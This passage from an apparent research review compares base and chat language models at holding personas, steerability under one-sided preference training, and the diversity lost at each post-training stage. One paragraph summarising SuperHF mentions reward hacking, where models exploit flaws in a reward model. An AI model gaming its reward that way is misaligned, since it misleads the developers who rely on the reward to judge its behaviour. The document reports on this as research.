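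The Qwen chat models predicted their own replies very well and people's replies poorly, as expected of models that write in a single voice. The three base models predicted their own replies less well than people's, which fits the complaint that base models sometimes wander off the subject. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near parity on the two kinds of text, which slightly overstates how close they were.

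Mistral's chat model lost much less than Qwen's. The labels "base" and "chat" therefore don't stand for zero and a fixed amount of post-training, and a result from one developer's models may not carry over to another's. The Qwen3 figures also don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the study included no Qwen3 model with only instruction tuning.

The base models' advantage was less consistent when Kang and colleagues compared the structure of conversations. In dialogues about bookings, they labelled each turn by its function, such as making a request or saying thank you, and compared sequences of up to three turns with the human ones. For three-turn sequences, the Qwen3 14B base model's distance from the human pattern was 0.33, and the reasoning model's was 0.39. The Llama and Mistral base models were also closer to the human pattern than their chat versions, but for both sizes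 of Qwen2.5 the chat model was slightly closer.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite result on perplexity. It measured how well models predict what users write to chatbots, given a short summary of the user's goal. On WildChat conversations, the perplexity of Llama 3 8B was 48.1 for the base model and 21.4 for the chat model. Kang and colleagues also used WildChat, with the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, and found 4.3 for the base model and 5.3 for the chat model.

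The two studies' figures for nearly the same base model differ by a factor of eleven, a much larger gap than either study found between that model's base and chat versions on WildChat. This is probably partly because Naous and colleagues included users' opening messages, which have no earlier text from which to infer the speaker, whereas Kang and colleagues chose later turns. Naous and colleagues may also have presented the messages in a chat template, which a base model has not been trained to use. The two samples from WildChat were different too. Whatever the cause, the set-up can matter more than post-training, and a comparison that suits one kind of model may put the other at a disadvantage.

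Both this measurement and Psych-201 also avoid the main difficulty of a long conversation, which is that a model has to continue from its own mistakes. If a base model playing Gaston wrote one reply that sounded like somebody else, that reply would become part of the evidence about who is speaking. Neither test can detect such errors building up, because humans wrote all the earlier turns.

### Faint characters and caricatures

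Opinion surveys show how strongly each kind of model responds to a persona at the outset. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested base and chat versions of Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on 59 questions about economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. The models answered without a persona and as members of six groups, including Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes.

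The prompt for the base models was an interview in which the participant said "I am a Democrat" and was then asked the survey question. The chat models were instructed to answer as a member of that group. In this task, which the researchers call emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in its own words, and another model matched the answers to the survey's options. In a second task, estimation, the model directly stated what percentage of the group would choose each option.

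The base models were better at emulation in every setting. Their average distance from the real survey results was 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the chat models, on a scale where 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap. But guessing equal shares for all four options scores 0.27, so the base models were barely better than that guess on this measure. They were clearly better than it on a second measure that gives credit for near misses. The chat models were generally better at estimation, although the two versions of Olmo 3 7B were almost level.

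Emulation measures realism and diversity together, since a hundred identical answers can't reproduce a divided population. The chat models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in their two-word phrases as the base models' answers were, even though the researchers had sampled the chat models more randomly to encourage variety. A low emulation score therefore doesn't mean that any single answer was out of character.

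In the base models' answers, groups such as Democrats and Republicans differed about 70% as much as the real groups did. In the chat models' answers, they differed about twice as much as the real groups. So a chat model told to be very conservative tends to exaggerate the description rather than ignore it.

Kang and colleagues found something similar in dialogues about planning a day out. Each simulated user had a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the real person and the base model both replied with a pleasantry. The chat model said it was doing well and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, chat models put three to seven times as many of their assigned wishes in each message as people or base models did. They also tended to copy the list's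 wording, which made the wishes easier to detect, so the count may exaggerate the gap.

Drawing on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a base model may speak directly as the Democrat, while a chat model may speak as an assistant imitating a Democrat. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training makes a model's output less varied without adding an assistant who imitates the character. Their results don't show which is right. The simpler account explains the repetitive answers well, but it needs an extra assumption to explain why the groups moved further apart.

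This initial difference matters for any later measurement of reversion. Suppose a chat model's Gaston begins at 10 on a scale of boastfulness and falls to 6, while a base model's Gaston begins at 5 and falls to 4. The chat model has lost more of its persona, but its Gaston is still more recognizable. Researchers would need to report both the loss and the remaining level, because reporting only one could make either model look better.

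### Keeping the user's role

Naous and colleagues came closer to measuring persistence. They prompted several chat models to play a person using a chatbot, the opposite of the assistant's role, and tested whether the models would stay in the user role after the chatbot replied.

In the first test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A model still playing the user should not supply it, because the user was the one who wanted to know. GPT-4o stayed in the role in 39% of cases, Llama 3 8B Instruct in 63% and GPT-4o mini in 80%. In the second test, the chatbot suggests a different subject instead of answering the question. GPT-4o kept to the user's original goal in 71% of cases and Llama 3 8B Instruct in 78%.

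Naous and colleagues interpret the failures in the first test as a return to the assistant role. That is plausible, and a return after a single exchange would be very fast. However, the chatbot had explicitly asked for an answer, so the model may only have been obeying that request. The same ambiguity applies to the Socratic tutor who gives in to a student. The prompted role is also partly at fault, because a real person might also offer a guess.

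The researchers did not run these tests on untrained base models. Instead they built user language models, which are models trained specifically to write the user's side of a conversation. They took 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT, summarized the user's goal in each, and trained Llama models to write the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far. They trained each size twice, once starting from the base model and once from the chat model, with these results:

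| Measure | 1B from base | 1B from chat | 8B from base | 8B from chat | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the user's role | 91.3% | 91.1% | 94.0% | 95.5% | not measured |
| Keeps to the original goal | 93.6% | 98.0% | 94.7% | 97.8% | not measured |
| Detector's confidence that a human wrote the text | 79.0% | 53.8% | 80.2% | 56.5% | 90.2% |
| Words shared with the summary of the goal | 3.1% | 8.4% | 2.7% | 8.9% | 1.7% |

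Models trained from a base model were not clearly better at staying in the role than models trained from a chat version, and the chat-based models kept to the goal slightly better. If assistant training had left a strong tendency to act as an assistant that further training could not remove, the chat-based models should have given away more answers.

But those models still showed the assistant's influence. They sounded more like AI and copied more words from the summary than the others, although all of them had learned from the same conversations. They were also worse at recognizing when a real user would have ended the conversation. A model can apparently take on a new role while keeping some of the assistant's voice, so it is useful to score style and staying in character separately, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did in their report on persona persistence.

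The role tests end with the user's second message, so they measure only whether a model stays in its role at the start of a conversation. GPT-4o often slipped immediately, but a model that passes could still slip at message 20. The base models were tested only after extensive training in the role that the test requires.

### The case for chat models

In the evidence so far, base models do clearly better than chat models on diversity and fairly consistently better on realism. There are good reasons to doubt that these advantages extend to long conversations, including some raised by the researchers who most favour base models.

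Base models often fail to produce a reply. In the survey experiment by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the judge discarded 13% to 21% of each base model's answers, even though it accepted messy replies as long as the beginning looked like an answer. Moon and colleagues gave base models long life stories to simulate players of economic games. The output sometimes turned into code or web markup, so they used a chat model to identify and reject such text.

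Moon and colleagues also report "semantic drift" in base models, which they attribute to the short segments of text used in training. To counter it, they repeated the persona's identity and political group during long simulations and filtered out unsuitable replies. They tested this in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. Without the reminders and filtering, Republican personas simulated by Mistral Small gave Democrats exactly as much as they gave other Republicans. With the reminders and filtering, they favoured their own side by 0.23, compared with 0.65 among real Republicans. The Democratic personas, however, fell from 0.66, which matched real Democrats, to 0.58. The benefit was mixed, but the use of reminders suggests that the researchers did not trust a base model to hold a persona unaided.

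Even training may not remove these problems in small models. The 8B user model that Naous and colleagues built from a base model occasionally repeated one of its earlier messages word for word or copied its entire goal. When they used it in longer conversations about mathematics and programming, they discarded such messages and generated new ones.

Chat models also need less preparation. A developer can write two sentences about a sceptical interviewer and expect a recognizable character, while a base model may need a life story or a sample of the character's dialogue. The caricatures in the survey and the over-eager trip planner are unrealistic, but they are also evidence that chat models respond strongly to a description. Someone building a product may prefer an exaggerated Gaston to one whose character barely shows.

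Neither base models nor chat models simulate every persona well. Kang and colleagues point out that suppressing knowledge is difficult for both, which makes it hard to simulate a student who doesn't understand fractions. Base models can reproduce many typical mistakes, though usually less often than real people make them.

Kang and colleagues combined a base model with a chat model to address the weaknesses of each, and they call the result a tandem model. The base model writes several possible replies, and the chat model chooses one without changing it. In one version, the chat model first writes down what the simulated person believes, wants and intends to do, and then chooses the reply that fits best. In the other, it checks the replies against a list of criteria and chooses the first that meets them all.

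On Reddit, a tandem in which the base model Mistral Small wrote replies and Qwen3 14B chose among them produced the equivalent of 5.4 distinct replies out of 8, with a MAUVE score of 0.93. When the same selector chose among replies written by the chat version of Qwen3 14B, the figures fell to 3.1 and 0.73. Most of the variety therefore came from the base writer. The Mistral tandem also reproduced the order of conversational moves in the booking dialogues better than any single model in the study.

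However, a selector doesn't always help. In the booking dialogues, the Mistral tandem had a MAUVE score of 0.87, but a tandem with Qwen3's base model as the writer scored 0.40, well below the 0.71 the base model scored alone.

A tandem might keep Gaston in character for a hundred rounds, since the chat model could check every reply against his description before it entered the conversation. It could also fail in a new way if the chat model began to select polite, assistant-like replies as the conversation grew. Kang and colleagues measured only single turns and tested neither possibility.

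### Why a fair test is hard to build

None of these studies compares a base model and its chat version playing the same character through a long conversation, and no published study appears to make that comparison across one model's checkpoints from pretraining to final release. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave conversations of several turns to future work. Several design choices could determine the result of such an experiment.

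The most obvious problem is the prompt, because a base model continues a document and a chat model replies inside a template. Binz and colleagues gave both kinds the same plain text, which is the cleanest way to compare them at predicting human choices, and found that chat models did worse with their usual template. In a test of reversion, though, removing the template may remove part of what researchers want to measure. Yun and colleagues found that a chat model without its template loses much of its assistant behavior, so it might keep Gaston's voice only because nothing in the text cues the assistant. A good test would run the chat model with and without its template to measure how much of the reversion depends on it.

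Unusable replies are a bigger problem in longer conversations. If 13% of a base model's replies were unusable and each failure were independent, the chance of getting through 20 turns without one would be about 6% (0.87^20). The real figure could be higher, because a long transcript shows the model what kind of text to write, or lower, because one piece of stray code makes more code likely. Researchers could replace each bad reply with a new one, but the rule for replacing them must not refer to the character, because rejecting out-of-character replies would make the base model seem better at keeping the persona than it is.

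Reversion also has no obvious meaning for a base model, which has no default persona to return to. The simplest solution is to compare both the base and chat models with the description of Gaston and with the chat model's default persona. If the base model stopped matching Gaston without moving toward that default, it would have lost the persona without reverting.

The test questions might favour the chat model. A personality interview requires a model to understand each question and choose a rating, and a base model that does this badly could seem to have lost its persona. Asking the same questions before the conversation begins would show how much of the error was already there.

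The remaining choice is which model writes the conversation history. If each model continues from its own replies, the test reflects ordinary use, but the two conversations soon diverge. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the history, researchers could save a long Gaston dialogue written by each model, then have both models answer the same new questions after each dialogue.

If the chat model answers as Gaston after the base model's dialogue but as an assistant after its own, then its earlier replies cause most of the reversion, and keeping them in character might be enough to prevent it. If it answers as an assistant even after a hundred rounds of convincing dialogue as Gaston, while the base model answers the same questions as Gaston, then post-training has probably weakened its tendency to take its character from the context, which is the data view. If both models lose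 Gaston equally after either dialogue, the cause must predate post-training, although the chat model may be the only one that then becomes the assistant.

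## Does more one-sided training make a model harder to steer?

Dierking and colleagues tested what happens as one kind of training gets stronger, which comparing a base model with its chat version cannot show. They trained copies of existing models toward one side of a disagreement about values and checked during training whether each copy could still take the other side when told to. This is the closest published test of the strong-optimization view, although it concerns values in single answers rather than characters in long conversations.

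### Training toward one side

The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a cultural dimension. The six dimensions are based on Geert Hofstede's work and include individualism against loyalty to a group, acceptance of hierarchy, and tolerance of uncertainty. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

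For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, for a total of twelve runs per model and setting. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF only on Llama-3.1. In the training prompts, they told the model to answer from the perspective it would normally take, and the target answers normally all came from the same side. For testing, they held out every question about work or family and a third of the questions on other topics.

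They gave the checkpoints three tests:

- **Default:** The model answers a question with no perspective specified.
- **Steerability:** The prompt adds a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and orders the model to follow it without exception. A question counts as a success only if the model can follow both ends of the dimension on request.
- **Recognition:** The prompt states a principle and asks which of the two answers fits it better, whatever the model would choose itself.

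A model that guessed at random would pass the steerability or recognition test on about a quarter of the questions, because it has to be right twice.

With supervised fine-tuning, all three models chose the trained side on nearly every held-out question well before the first pass through the data ended. In Llama-3.1, steerability fell from 88% to 0.9% after three passes, and recognition fell from 76% to 11%. Both fell about as much on questions about work and family, which the training questions never covered. The final scores are well below chance because the model picked the trained side whichever side the prompt asked for.

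The researchers then removed the two options and asked the Llama models to explain their view in their own words. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, placed each answer on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral.

| Training updates | Steerability, multiple choice | Default in own words (7 = trained side) | Told to take the other side, in own words (7 = other side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
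| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

Although the models had trained only on multiple-choice questions, the new default carried over to free writing, and the loss of steerability partly did too. After 1,314 updates, models instructed to take the opposing side almost never picked that option in multiple-choice questions, but their free-text answers still leaned toward it on average. In GPT-4.1 mini, free-text steerability stayed high through most of training and declined at the last two checkpoints. Playing Gaston is also free writing, so these results are a better guide to personas than the multiple-choice results. They show instructions becoming less effective rather than failing almost completely.

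### What a weaker penalty does

The figures below are penalty weights, converted from the inverse values that Dierking and colleagues report, so a smaller number means a weaker penalty.

The clearest result comes from the DPO runs, in which the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini for the same number of steps with penalty weights of 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every weight, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at a weight of 2 and fell below 25% at 0.05. So two models with nearly the same default can differ greatly in how often they follow instructions to depart from it.

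A weight of 0.05 is within the range that Slocum and colleagues called typical, and it is the fixed setting in open-instruct, a current training codebase, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. The data were far from typical, though, because every preferred answer came from one side.

The RLHF runs covered a wider range of penalty weights. The table shows the final Llama-3.1 models, averaged over the twelve runs.

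| Penalty weight | Chose the trained side by default | Probability on the two answer letters | Usable free-text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 41% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 13% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 20% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 36% | 91% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 29% | 87% |
| 0.002 | 86% | 41% | 66% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 41% | 67% |

The default generally moved further toward the trained side as the penalty weakened. The dip at 0.002 may be chance, because the researchers ran each configuration only once. In the multiple-choice test, steerability and recognition declined at every weight, and faster when the penalty was weaker.

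These runs also confirm that the penalty weight β means little without the scale of the reward. In the run toward accepting hierarchy, the typical difference in reward between the two answers was 0.42. With that difference, the exponential formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of the trained answer by about 8 when β is 0.2 and by more than a billion when β is 0.02. In the run toward competitive achievement, the difference was only 0.08, which gives multipliers of 1.5 and 55 at the same two values. The hierarchy run adopted the trained side when β was 0.02 or lower, while the achievement run did so only at 0.005 and 0.002.

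In free writing, however, a weaker penalty did not reduce steerability. After 48 updates, every RLHF model scored close to its starting 6.28. By the end of training, scores had fallen to between about 4.3 and 5.5, and the models with a strong penalty were among the lowest. The model with a penalty weight of 0.1 scored 4.31, while the one with a weight of 0.001 scored 5.38. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the loss was related to the length of training, not to the penalty.

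One possible reason is that their penalty was unusually narrow. To avoid sampling, they calculated it only from the relative odds of the two permitted answers. It could stop the model from shifting toward one answer, but it did not limit how much probability the model moved to other text. The model put over 90% of its probability on the two answer letters before training, but only 13% after training with a penalty weight of 0.1. So a strong penalty in these runs did not keep the model as a whole close to the reference. A penalty on complete free-text replies might have protected free-text steerability better, but the experiment did not include one.

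### When the raters disagree

Because real raters seldom agree on everything, Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs with the preference reversed on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At the weakest penalty, the default settled on the trained side 92% of the time with no labels reversed, 93% with a quarter reversed, and 70% with 45% reversed.

This is because the reward models learned the majority preference and applied it nearly everywhere. Even with a quarter of the labels reversed, they scored the majority's side higher on at least 83% of the held-out questions in every dimension. Nothing in a question indicated that its label had been reversed.

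If raters usually prefer the assistant's voice, a reward model could learn to score that voice higher in general, unless the training data contain enough persona conversations in which raters prefer the character's voice.

### "Can't" and "won't"

A model that fails to take the opposing side might be unable to identify that side's answer, or it might identify the answer but not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures and separate them with the recognition test. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test. On a smaller set, it identified the right answer but did not choose it when instructed to.

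Further fine-tuning restored steerability in the Llama models where it had fallen to almost zero. This training used only recognition questions, covering both ends of each dimension. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of the questions. In the run toward short-term orientation, however, that share dropped to 35%. In free writing, steerability reached 6.63, above the original model's 6.28.

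Some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the two tests. In both, the model reads a principle and a question and picks one of the same two answers, and the researchers acknowledge that practice on one could transfer to the other. Many of the repaired models also gave the answer letters little probability, but this does not explain the result, because average steerability was still 95% in the five runs where the letters kept at least half of the probability.

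"Can't" may be too strong a word for the failure, because the models still knew the opposing view. They could argue for it in their own words, and a few updates restored recognition. A simpler explanation is that training taught them to pick one kind of answer to this kind of question, whatever the prompt asked them to do with it. That habit would lower both scores.

A second dataset also suggests that recognition and steerability are less closely linked than the main experiment implies. Dierking and colleagues used Pew survey questions on which majorities of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans take opposite positions. Before training, the model could be steered on 46% of these questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%, so it often followed a perspective it had apparently failed to recognize. After one-sided fine-tuning, steerability fell to 31% while recognition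 rose to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%.

The repair matters to the strong-optimization view mainly because it made the models easier to steer through more training. Steerability recovered because the new examples required the models to use the principle in the prompt. The amount of post-training alone therefore does not determine how steerable a model is.

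### Setting the mix of perspectives in advance

The researchers also changed the training objective to prevent default collapse. Their method, stance-distribution matching, lets a developer specify how often each perspective should appear in a model's answers. It adds a second penalty to the usual objective:

average reward − β KL(π, π₀) − μ KL(p, q).

The first two terms are those of ordinary RLHF. In the last one, p is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, q is the developer's target, and μ is the weight of the new penalty. (The paper writes both weights as inverses.) For a single prompt, the best possible share of a perspective s is proportional to

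p_RLHF(s)^(1 − α) · q(s)^α, where α = μ/(μ + β),

and p_RLHF is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose RLHF alone would give one perspective 99% of the answers and the developer wants an even split. With equal weights on the two penalties, the favored perspective gets 91%. If μ is nine times β, it gets 61%. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of the answers stay as RLHF would have left them, so the model can still learn to give better answers of each kind.

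In practice, a judge model rates sampled answers, and training compares the mix across all relevant questions with the target, so the model can meet the target while always taking the same side on any particular question. The researchers tested this method in two runs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model. In one, they rewarded competitive achievement and set a target for attitudes to hierarchy. The share of answers favoring achievement rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the hierarchy target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the rewarded dimension partly conflicted with the target, and the divergence fell only from 1.12 to 0.67.

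Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability. The method also solves a different problem from reversion. Someone who asks for Gaston wants him in every reply, but a model that produced him in only half of its replies would perfectly match a target of an even split.

### Earlier experiments with the penalty

Older experiments with the KL penalty measured how varied a model's answers were, not how well it followed instructions. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to a prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuned the model on that answer with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They report that without a penalty, models often collapse onto a single output, as Korbak and colleagues described, both in their own experiments and in earlier work. Adding the penalty lowered the reward somewhat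 but greatly reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward model, which they measured by how similar the outputs were.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found a result that points the other way. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then applied RLHF with a penalty, weighted at 0.05, for diverging from the fine-tuned model. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF clearly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post. When they increased the penalty to try to recover that variety, it fell further, and the summaries also got worse.

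The exponential formula cannot explain this outcome, because its optimum approaches the reference model as the penalty grows, and the reference model gave the more varied summaries. The cause must therefore lie in how training proceeded, not in its theoretical target. Kirk and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation. Unstable training is one possible cause, since Mukobi and colleagues found that 37% of their RLHF runs broke down as they varied the settings, and only 15% increased the reward.

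β is also only an indirect control on how far a model moves. RLHF Book describes how the first project to apply RLHF to language models did not fix β at all. It set a target for the KL divergence and kept adjusting β, raising it when the model had moved too far and lowering it when the model had moved too little. A comparison based on the distance each model had actually moved would be more informative than one based on β alone.

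Removing the penalty entirely is risky, but a stronger penalty does not reliably preserve more of the original model. The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini support the expected relationship between the penalty and steerability, while the free-text RLHF results and Kirk and colleagues' summaries do not.

### From values to characters

The DPO runs help test the data view against the strong-optimization view, because every preferred answer came from one side while the penalty varied. In its simplest form, the data view predicts a strong pull at every penalty weight, and the default showed one. But steerability survived under the strong penalty and mostly disappeared under the weak one, as the strong-optimization view predicts. The recognition training supports the data view, since different examples restored the steerability that earlier ones had removed. Both the examples and the optimization pressure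 evidently matter, at least for values.

Ordinary chat models have not shown a comparable loss in their ability to play characters. The models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested had been through their developers' full post-training, and they still played Gaston recognizably in the first round. Developers probably avoid the extreme result by training on many instructions to adopt a role or a style. Dierking and colleagues deliberately left such instructions out of their experiment, so the size of its effect is weak evidence about commercial models.

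The steering test is also easier than a long conversation in one respect, because the instruction is worded as strongly as possible and comes right before the question, with no earlier replies to weaken its effect. The test therefore measures whether a model can be steered, not whether it stays steered over many turns.

One-sided training could still make a model drop a persona sooner, even with little visible effect in the first round, as the strong-optimization view predicts. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model toward the assistant's voice with different penalty weights, select the copies that play Gaston equally well at first, and compare how long each stays in character over the same long dialogue.

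The recognition test would be useful there too. At several points in the dialogue, researchers could show the model two replies to a request for a shortbread recipe and ask which one Gaston would give. If the model picked the boastful reply but kept writing in the assistant's voice, it could still recognize Gaston, and a short reminder might be enough to make it write as him again. If it could no longer pick the right reply, the long conversation would have weakened its ability to recognize him as well.

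## Which training stage narrows the model most?

Dierking and colleagues trained on deliberately one-sided data, whereas developers usually combine several methods and a mixture of data. To find where ordinary post-training narrows a model, researchers need checkpoints saved between the stages. The Allen Institute for AI released such checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models, along with the training data. Karouzos and colleagues sampled answers from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model and measured how varied the answers were. They didn't give the models personas to play, so their results are only indirect evidence about reversion to the default persona.

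### Three routes from one base model

One of the 13 versions is the base model, and the other 12 come from three lines of training that start from it:

- **Think (three checkpoints)** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They followed this with DPO and then reinforcement learning.
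- **Instruct (three checkpoints)** answers directly. It went through the same three methods, but its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources and included calls to outside software.
- **RL-Zero (six checkpoints)** skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with separate runs for mathematics, code, precise instructions and a general mix. They also trained two further versions, for mathematics and code, for more steps.

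The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested questions. Each model answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers measured the diversity of the answers in four ways. They removed Think's reasoning to compare only final answers. The table shows the results on the PRISM dataset, which is also where Luz de Araujo and colleagues got their requests for recipes and travel plans.

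| Measure | What it captures | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | Variety of word sequences, adjusted for length (0 to 1) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SBERT distance | Average difference in meaning between two answers (0 = same meaning) | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| NLI score | Logical relation between answers (0 = they imply each other, 1 = neutral, above 1 = they contradict each other) | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
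| Vendi Score | Effective number of different answers out of 16 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Post-training made the wording more varied but the meaning much less varied, so counting only distinct phrases would have suggested that diversity increased. The Vendi Score uses the same similarities as the SBERT distance, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether that reflects a real range of opinions or incoherence.

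### The loss at each stage

The next table gives the change in SBERT distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both lines that included it. This favors the data view, because the formula behind the strong-optimization view doesn't apply to training without a reward. Think and Instruct also used the same methods in the same order, with similar numbers of fine-tuning examples, yet lost diversity at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's two teachers.

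In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Instruct from the Think model, which had already been fine-tuned. In a trial, this raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. Because of this starting point, Instruct began its fine-tuning with 38% of the base model's diversity, and it finished with 62%. The second round of fine-tuning therefore made the model more varied, which is hard to explain if more training always narrows a model.

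Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of that recovery may come from retraining a narrowed model on anything new. To separate the two effects, someone would have to fine-tune the base model directly on Instruct's data.

### Contested questions and stories

Instruct's data were less protective on the tasks closest to playing a character than they were on average. The table compares the losses on six of the 15 tasks.

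| Task | Think, lost in fine-tuning | Instruct, lost by the end of fine-tuning | Think, finally kept | Instruct, finally kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested questions (PRISM) | 75% | 65% | 22% | 22% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 56% | 49% | 37% | 37% |
| Difficult user requests (WildBench) | 52% | 61% | 52% | 35% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 66% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Predicting what code will do (CRUXEval) | 60% | 9% | 38% | 26% |
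| Algebra (MATH) | 63% | 10% | 43% | 39% |

Most of Instruct's advantage after fine-tuning came from tasks such as algebra and predicting what code will do. Instruct's fine-tuning restored only about 13% of the diversity that Think's had removed on PRISM and about 12% on stories, and it reduced diversity further on WildBench. Instruct's broader data led to the same final level of diversity on PRISM, though Karouzos and colleagues may be right in arguing that two teachers can't represent the range of perspectives that contested questions require.

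Instruct's data may also have been less varied than Karouzos and colleagues assume. They list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among its sources, but Ettinger and colleagues report replacing answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 may therefore have written much of Instruct's ordinary chat data. If so, the small recovery on PRISM would be expected under the data view, but the comparison is a poor test of the effect of training on answers from many models.

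Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. A judge model preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's about 97% of the time, and a base model's 16 stories can differ partly because several of them are bad. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among right ones. Removing errors accounted for more than 90% of the lost variety on one programming test but less than a fifth on a test of following exact instructions. They couldn't make the same separation on PRISM because contested questions have no answer key.

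### What DPO added

DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO removed more than a third of Instruct's remaining diversity and only about a tenth of Think's.

The preference data also differed. For Think, Ettinger and colleagues took every preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. For Instruct, they turned off the Qwen models' reasoning, added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model, and limited the difference in length between the two answers in some pairs. Any of these changes could have affected the loss.

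No human rater chose between the two Qwen answers, so a human preference for familiar text can't directly explain the narrowing in those pairs. But the preferred answers all came from one model, which makes the data more uniform. DPO could therefore have narrowed Instruct because of its objective, because the preferred answers were uniform, or both.

Instruct had more diversity after fine-tuning but slightly less at the end. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how far. They think raising the final level would probably require changing the training algorithm. This supports the strong-optimization view more than the stage table alone does.

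### Switching off the reasoning

Think might give similar answers because it reasons its way to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, so the model had to answer immediately. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task.

The detailed figures support that conclusion for contested questions but not for summaries. Without reasoning, Think's SBERT distance on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. However, the judge preferred those summaries to the reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2% with reasoning, so much of the extra variety may consist of mistakes.

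For prompts like those in PRISM, the narrowing persists without visible reasoning. Turning off a model's reasoning therefore probably won't restore the base model's range of speakers, although this test covers only answers without a persona.

### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Ettinger and colleagues trained both Think and Instruct using a reinforcement learning method without a KL penalty. They say that leaving it out allows freer updates and did not make training unstable. Karouzos and colleagues report that the RL-Zero runs had no penalty either. The previous generation did use one, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a final model trained with a penalty weight of 0.1.

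These stages caused some of the smallest losses despite their weak penalty, which suggests that a weak penalty alone is not enough to narrow a model. The losses may have been small because the developers still limited the size of each update.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that leaving out the penalty let Think recover kinds of answers that earlier stages had suppressed. The evidence for this is thin, because Instruct also had no penalty at this stage but lost diversity, and none of the 13 models has a matching run with a penalty. Think's gains in diversity came mostly from summaries, code and instructions. It gained one percentage point on PRISM and lost one on stories.

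RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence against the strong-optimization view than it appears, because a model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity. Most of the RL-Zero runs had narrow rewards, and they changed the model much less than the full training did. On grade-school mathematics, the RL-Zero models gave a correct first answer 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

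The longer code run is more informative. It raised the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 1.6% to 66.5% while keeping 97% of the base model's diversity on PRISM. On another programming test, the score rose only from 23.9% to 25.4%, so the model may mainly have learned the format that HumanEval requires. Either way, a large change in one behavior barely narrowed the model's answers to contested questions. This is consistent with the formula, because a test of whether code works doesn't favor any particular voice.

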